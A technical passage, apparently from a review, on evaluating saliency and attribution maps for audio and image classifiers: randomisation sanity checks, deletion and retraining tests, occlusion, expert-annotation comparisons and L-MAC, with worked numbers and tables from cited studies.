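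Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the map would still look like the input even if the gradient were random numbers.

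Researchers had already disputed the result for Integrated Gradients. An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity came from ignoring signs and counting pixels equal to the baseline. About 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits were black, like the baseline, and scored 0 for every network, which pushed the correlation towards 1. Without those pixels it fell to about 0.4, roughly the correlation they got between two copies of the same image multiplied by different random numbers. A mostly silent spectrogram with a silent baseline would inflate the correlation in the same way.

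Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can determine the test's outcome. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as classifying a pair of photographs by only one of them. For an espresso next to a baboon, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network and both objects with the random one. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests as well as the plain gradient did.

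*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further problems with the randomization test. The test favours noisy methods, because maps made of random noise don't resemble each other and so score very well. It also penalises maps for keeping their structure, although a good map should keep some of it while the lower layers still have their trained weights. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of random weights above them can make the lake important. In a different test, which covered important regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. That test may favour smooth maps because it hides whole patches, but the result shows that the two kinds of evaluation can rank methods in opposite orders.

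Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from sanity checks on images do not transfer directly to text, so they may not transfer directly to spectrograms either. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made Gradient × Input pass by comparing the gradients of all class logits and setting irrelevant pixels to zero. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a later version of the test that averages over noisy inputs to make the result more stable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the test's shortcomings.

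Adebayo and colleagues did not include occlusion, but recent studies have run the weight test on related methods. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), maps from LIME and KernelSHAP kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the originals after full randomisation, although the ranking of pixels changed substantially. Both methods score segments that follow outlines in the picture, so those outlines appear on the map regardless of the network's weights. SLIC segments on a spectrogram would cause the same problem, which fixed rectangular windows avoid.

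Cosine similarity can also overstate how alike two maps are. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image transformer, RISE maps for the trained and random networks had a cosine similarity close to 1, although their rankings and most important patches agreed much less. The large constant in RISE scores raises the cosine similarity.

Ordinary occlusion has a weakness similar to that of Integrated Gradients. Each drop is the sum, over the occluded bins, of the change in each bin's value multiplied by its average gradient. With silence as the fill, the changes are largest where the sound is loudest, so even an untrained network will tend to show large positive or negative drops there. A map of absolute drops may therefore look like the spectrogram. A user who has the network's code can check for this by running the same windows and fill on an untrained copy, then comparing the two networks' signed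 drops by rank.

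## Which maps describe audio classifiers most faithfully?

In a January 2026 comparison on machine sounds, occlusion maps matched a detector's behaviour much better than three kinds of gradient-based map did. But the test hid parts of the spectrogram, which is also how occlusion makes its maps. Other studies of audio maps have used different tests, and some left occlusion out.

A map can look convincing without being faithful to what the classifier's output depends on. In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) trained a network that distinguished two regional song types of Bewick's wren with 94.8% accuracy. They then compared four kinds of map by eye on one recording of each type. They found DeepLIFT the easiest for birdsong experts to interpret because it highlighted only the song, and they criticized Grad-CAM for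 often highlighting the reverberation after the song. However, comparing the maps by eye cannot show which is more faithful. The recordings were made in two states, and if the song types came mostly from different places, the reverberation could have helped the network tell them apart. Grad-CAM's map would then be the more faithful one.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

A deletion test checks a map by running the classifier on altered inputs:

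1. Rank the bins or segments by their scores on the map.
2. Hide the highest-ranked one, run the classifier and record the target score.
3. Hide the next one as well, and continue until everything is hidden.
4. Average the recorded scores, including the score of the original input.

A low average is good because it means the map ranks the important parts first. Suppose four segments contribute 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to a score of 1. Deleting them in that order gives scores of 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.3. The reverse order gives 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.7.

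An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the most important parts first, so a high average classifier score is good. With the same fill, it runs the classifier on the same inputs as a deletion test that hides the least important parts first, so the two averages are equal.

A fast early drop in a network's score doesn't always mean that a map is faithful. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, changing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients made an image network's score fall fastest in the early steps, but the score then levelled off. The review treats this as an adversarial effect, in which changing some pixels lowers the score without removing the object. Occlusion maps did not have this problem.

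Deletion also gives the classifier inputs unlike any in its training data. Retraining tests avoid this by hiding the top-ranked part of every training and test example, training a new network on the results and measuring its accuracy. But the new network can learn to use cues that the original ignored, so its accuracy may stay high even if the map correctly showed what the original used.

The outline of the hidden part can also reveal the correct answer. Suppose a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so hiding the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the correct side, and a retrained network can learn to answer correctly from the patch's position. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on small photographs in ten classes.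 For one kind of map, a network that received only the outlines of the hidden parts reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that received the full photographs.

One remedy is to fill each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hidden region hard to detect. One test of this fill ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a constant fill (a correlation of −0.01) but correlated at 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining the classifier then made little difference to the rankings, and skipping it cut the time per method from 78 minutes to 33 seconds. On a spectrogram, however, this fill would restore a steady hum across a hidden time slice, as filling with the per-frequency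 mean does.

### Fourteen machines and five frequency bands

Buck and colleagues compared occlusion, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on their machine-sound detector, which reads magnitude spectrograms and gives a higher anomaly score the further a recording lies from normal ones. The data covered 14 types of machine, with 1,000 normal recordings of each for training and 200 recordings of each for testing. The test had four steps:

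1. Compute a map for each recording, make its values non-negative and scale them to sum to one.
2. Divide the frequencies up to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz and average the map within each band.
3. Set one band of the spectrogram to zero and record the absolute change in the anomaly score. Repeat for the other bands.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the band averages and the changes in score. A value of 1 means that the map ranks the bands perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

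| Machine | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandsaw | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.090 |
| Bearing | 0.889 | −0.054 | 0.424 | 0.311 |
| Fan | 0.976 | 0.239 | 0.389 | 0.292 |
| Gearbox | 0.595 | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.332 |
| Grinder | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.949 | 0.383 |
| Shaker | 0.974 | 0.579 | 0.449 | 0.371 |
| Slider | 0.943 | 0.781 | 0.474 | 0.502 |
| Toy car | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.480 | 0.225 |
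| Toy drone | 0.529 | 0.788 | 0.381 | 0.341 |
| Toy N-scale train | 0.639 | −0.154 | 0.595 | 0.680 |
| Toy tank | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.592 | 0.249 |
| Toy train | 0.961 | −0.253 | 0.380 | 0.509 |
| Vacuum | 0.968 | 0.605 | 0.367 | 0.320 |
| Valve | 0.726 | 0.209 | 0.353 | 0.751 |
| Overall | 0.884 | 0.536 | 0.530 | 0.400 |

Occlusion had the highest correlation on nine of the 14 machines. The overall scores are averages on a transformed scale (Fisher's z), which gives extra weight to correlations near 1. Ordinary averages of the 14 rows are 0.82 for occlusion, 0.44 for Grad-CAM, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.38 for SmoothGrad. Occlusion scores highest with either kind of average, but the order of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients changes.

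The paper describes step 3 in two ways. One passage says the researchers retrained the network with each band missing, but the definition of the change in score mentions only zeroing the band in the input. A retrained network could learn to rely on other bands, and its anomaly scores would not be directly comparable with the original's. A correlation of 0.884 would then be surprising, so the researchers probably used the original network for this test. They did retrain the network for a separate experiment on detection accuracy.

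The p-values in the paper cannot belong to the correlations beside them. With the same number of observations, a larger correlation must have a smaller p-value. But for the bandsaw, a correlation of 0.640 has a p-value of 0.120, while one of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000. For the toy N-scale train, a correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861. The overall scores follow from the 14 rows, so the mistake may affect only the p-values, but without them there is no usable measure of how certain the results are.

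It is also unclear whether each correlation compares the five bands within one recording or pools the bands of all 200 recordings. If it pools them, a map that always highlighted low frequencies would score well if the network generally relied on those frequencies, even if the map didn't help explain a particular recording.

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because the test and the method both hide part of the spectrogram and measure the change in output. Making the maps non-negative may add to this advantage, though the researchers do not specify how they did it. Suppose they took absolute values, and one bin raises the anomaly score by 5 while its neighbour lowers it by 5. A fine-grained map would give the two bins an average importance of 5, although zeroing both leaves the score unchanged. An occlusion window that covers both bins would correctly show 0.

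Buck and colleagues also expect a reliable map to assign low importance to any band whose removal improves detection. For one group of machines, removing everything above 6,400 Hz and retraining raised the AUC (the chance that the network ranks a random anomaly above a random normal recording) from 73.5% to 76.8%. But if the original network did worse because it used those frequencies, a faithful map should highlight them. An engineer could then use the map to identify the harmful band and filter it out.

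### Do separately trained networks give the same map?

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether a method gives similar maps for retrained versions of the same network. They adapted wav2vec2, a speech network that reads waveforms, to three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and working out the action, object and location in a spoken command. They trained nine versions for each task, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

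For each of the 36 pairs of versions, they measured what share of the top-scoring 20% of positions the two maps had in common. Random maps would share about 20% of these positions. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Feature Ablation, a form of occlusion that hides preset segments one at a time, here with silence.

With fine-grained maps, the typical overlap was below 60% in almost every condition. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent, and LIME was often barely better than chance. LIME and Feature Ablation divided waveforms into 10 ms segments, so a three-second recording had 300 segments. Averaging the fine-grained scores within each word made little difference.

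Hiding whole words directly gave much higher agreement for the spoken commands, though less for location than for action and object. Shen and colleagues consider this the only condition with acceptable reliability. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer choices, since a five-word command has only one word in its top 20%. The result also fits the task, because the command depends on particular words, while clues to a speaker's identity are spread over the whole recording.

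The level of agreement across networks does not prove whether the maps are right or wrong. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different backup cues, in which case faithful maps should differ. A method that only marked the loudest moments would produce the same map for all nine networks, whatever cues they used. Shen and colleagues likewise distinguish reliability, which they measured, from validity, which they left for later work.

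### Maps against experts' marks

Comparing a map with human annotations shows whether it highlights the sound that an expert considers important. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of an industrial wood planer. Experts marked the abnormal intervals in 46 ten-second recordings, of which 34 were of uneven or thick boards, 10 of stuck boards and 2 of broken boards.

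The researchers trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal spectrograms and so make larger errors on unusual ones. The first trained on complete spectrograms, and the second learned to restore the 30% of each spectrogram that was hidden in patches of 4 by 4 bins. They compared six kinds of map, none of them based on occlusion: the reconstruction error, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines) and Grad-CAM.

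Each map was compared with the experts' marks by adding up its values over frequency, keeping only the highest peaks and checking which seconds contained one. The F-score combines the share of marked seconds that the map found with the share of its detections that were correct. The highest F-score was 0.63, for the plain gradient on the network trained with masks. The other network's highest was 0.55, for its error map. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several peak thresholds, chosen on the same 46 recordings used for scoring. They also don't measure whether the maps marked the right frequencies.

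Agreement with experts is a test of plausibility, so Elrashid and colleagues added a test of faithfulness. They replaced the moments that a map had marked with the network's own reconstruction, which should sound more normal, and measured the fall in error:

F = max(0, 1 − E₂/E₁)

where E₁ is the original reconstruction error and E₂ is the error after the replacement. The error map of the network trained with masks did best. However, if the network reproduces the replaced frames exactly and the rest as before, F is simply the share of the original error that those frames contained. The error map picks the frames with the most error, so it has an advantage much like occlusion's in the frequency-band test.

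In one version of the test, the researchers replaced only the seconds that both the map and the experts had marked. This prevents a map from scoring well just by marking most of the recording, but it also removes the penalty for marking the wrong moments. The test then measures a mixture of faithfulness and agreement with the experts.

### L-MAC and the size of the mask

Paissan and colleagues compared L-MAC, their mask-producing network, with gradient-based methods, SHAP and an earlier audio method, but not with ordinary occlusion. They used a convolutional classifier for 50 kinds of environmental sound. In one experiment, they added speech to the clips and used each map to mask the STFT. They measured how often the classifier still assigned the original class to the kept part, how often it was more confident in that class for the kept part than for the complete clip, and how far the class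 score fell when they removed the marked part.

| Mask | Average mask value | Same class | More confident | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 0.05 | 83% | 70.8% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 73% | 20.4% | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 13% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 11% | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.01 | 16% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Everything kept | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.35 |

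Removing the small part of the spectrogram that L-MAC marked lowered the classifier's score almost as much as removing the entire spectrogram. L-MAC also beat Grad-CAM with a mask about a quarter the size of Grad-CAM's. But its lead was smaller on clips more like its training data. There, when given only the part L-MAC marked, the classifier predicted the original class just 42% of the time, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM.

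The comparison with the other gradient-based maps is less fair. Their average mask values were mostly close to zero, so keeping only the part of the spectrogram they selected silenced almost all of it, and removing that part left the spectrogram almost unchanged. These maps would have scored badly even if they had ranked the bins well. A fairer test would keep the same number of top-ranked bins for every method. L-MAC was also trained to optimize nearly the same quantities that these measures evaluate.

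Two further checks give L-MAC some support. In a retraining test, removing the bins that L-MAC ranked highest lowered accuracy faster than removing random bins. When the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, L-MAC's maps changed while Grad-CAM's stayed almost the same, although Grad-CAM had passed this check on photographs. But L-MAC's decoder takes the classifier's internal values as input, so random weights give it inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its output would probably change whether or not the original maps were faithful.

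An explanation can be more plausible to listeners but less faithful to the classifier. In the listening test, fifteen people rated how well each audible explanation matched the predicted class, taking sound quality into account. On five mixtures of two sounds, L-MAC scored 64.0 out of 100, and a version adjusted for better sound scored 67.2. On a larger set of such mixtures, the kept part raised the classifier's confidence in 60.6% of clips without the adjustment and 45.9% with it.

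### When the test resembles the map

Testing an occlusion map by hiding the same windows in the same way measures only how well the map predicts the effect of that kind of hiding. Suppose a classifier reacts to any sudden gap in a sound, whatever the gap replaces. A map made by replacing windows with silence will show these reactions, and a test that silences the same windows will reproduce them. The map will get a perfect score without showing which sounds the classifier uses. García-Peguinho and colleagues call such evaluation circular when nobody knows the correct explanation, and they decided not to rank methods this way.

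In the machine-sound study, occlusion and the test both replaced the hidden part of the spectrogram with zeros. This cannot explain all of occlusion's lead, because Integrated Gradients also used a baseline of zeros. Occlusion was the only method that, like the test, hid one part of the spectrogram and left the rest intact.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much a matching fill helps on photographs. It compared methods in 40 versions of the deletion test, which differed in the fill, the number of segments and the network. Deleting the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and deleting the least important first produced 23.

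They trace much of this disagreement to how quickly a fill destroys the prediction. Suppose hiding segments in random order gives an average class probability of 0.1. Hiding the most important segments first can lower this average by at most 0.1, even with a perfect map, so good and bad maps get similar scores. If the least important segments are hidden first, a good map can raise the average by up to 0.9. With a gentler fill, hiding the most important segments first may be more informative.

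Their remedy is to subtract the average for most-important-first deletion from the average for least-important-first deletion. In the example with four segments, this gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With this measure, the 40 versions of the test produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. They then used it to compare a wider set of methods on one network, with photographs divided into 25 segments:

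| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst other fill | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.35 |
| Occlusion of one segment at a time, same fill | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.05 |

A mismatched fill worsened the Shapley values' scores by up to 0.07, but they still beat every other method. Ordinary occlusion did slightly worse than LRP even with a matching fill, so occlusion does not always win tests that hide regions. The Shapley values probably did better because, like the deletion test, they account for many combinations of hidden segments. Buck and colleagues did not test such a method, so their results cannot show whether it would have beaten occlusion on machine sounds.

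Both sets of Shapley values used the same 25 segments as the test, so changing the fill removed only part of their advantage. The gradient-based methods score individual pixels, and Blücher and colleagues had to average those scores within each segment. A more demanding comparison would also use test segments that differ in size and shape from those used by any map.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how easily a researcher could choose a favourable test. On handwritten digits with noise as the fill, the plain gradient scored 20.2 and LRP scored 25.2, where lower is better. With blurring, LRP scored 19.3 and the gradient scored 23.0. They tried 18 combinations of fill, step size and normalisation on four image collections. On chest X-rays, they could make any of their three methods rank first by changing these settings. On large photographs,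 the plain gradient ranked first even under the settings chosen to favour each of the other two methods, although it had the worst average rank over all 18 combinations.

They propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The ranks varied widely between settings, so LRP and KernelSHAP are effectively tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it needs many more runs, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. It also cannot remove a bias that all the settings share, such as any bias from replacing pixels, which all of these tests do.

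### Sounds with known evidence

Synthetic examples let researchers remove part of an input without filling the gap with substitute values. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial pictures of birds with removable parts, so a researcher can produce the same picture without the beak, for example, and see how the classifier's output changes.

Sound is well suited to this because waveforms add. If someone mixes a bark with traffic noise, leaving out the bark restores exactly the traffic that was underneath it, which no fill for a finished recording can do reliably. Paissan and colleagues made mixtures of two known sounds but still scored the maps by masking them. A test could use such mixtures as follows:

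1. Mix three separate recordings, such as a bark, speech and traffic, at known times and levels.
2. Run the classifier on all eight combinations of the three sounds, including silence.
3. Calculate the drop in the target score when each sound is missing from the full mixture. Calculate each sound's Shapley value as well.
4. Compute the maps for the full mixture, and add up each map's scores over the bins where each sound is clearly the loudest.
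5. Compare occlusion maps with the drops and KernelSHAP maps with the Shapley values, over many mixtures.

Step 5 distinguishes errors in a map from differences in what the map measures. For example, if a clip contains two barks and either one is enough for the classifier to recognize the sound, a test based only on score drops would penalize a correct KernelSHAP map.

This test shows which sound matters but not which part of it, and it has to leave out bins that two sounds share about equally. The mixtures may also be unlike the recordings the classifier was trained on. Knowing where a sound is does not reveal whether the classifier uses it, which is also a weakness of the earlier test with singing inserted at known positions. Running the classifier on the combinations of sounds addresses this for whole sounds, because a sound that doesn't change the output in any combination is irrelevant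 for that clip.

Someone who trains the classifier can go further by adding known evidence to the training clips. For example, they could add a quiet 3,000 Hz tone to every training clip of one class and, after training, add the same tone to clips of other classes. If the prediction switches to the first class, the classifier uses the tone, and a faithful map for those clips should mark that narrow band. But a single tone is much easier to find than evidence spread over several harmonics, so a method that passes this test may still fail on ordinary sounds.
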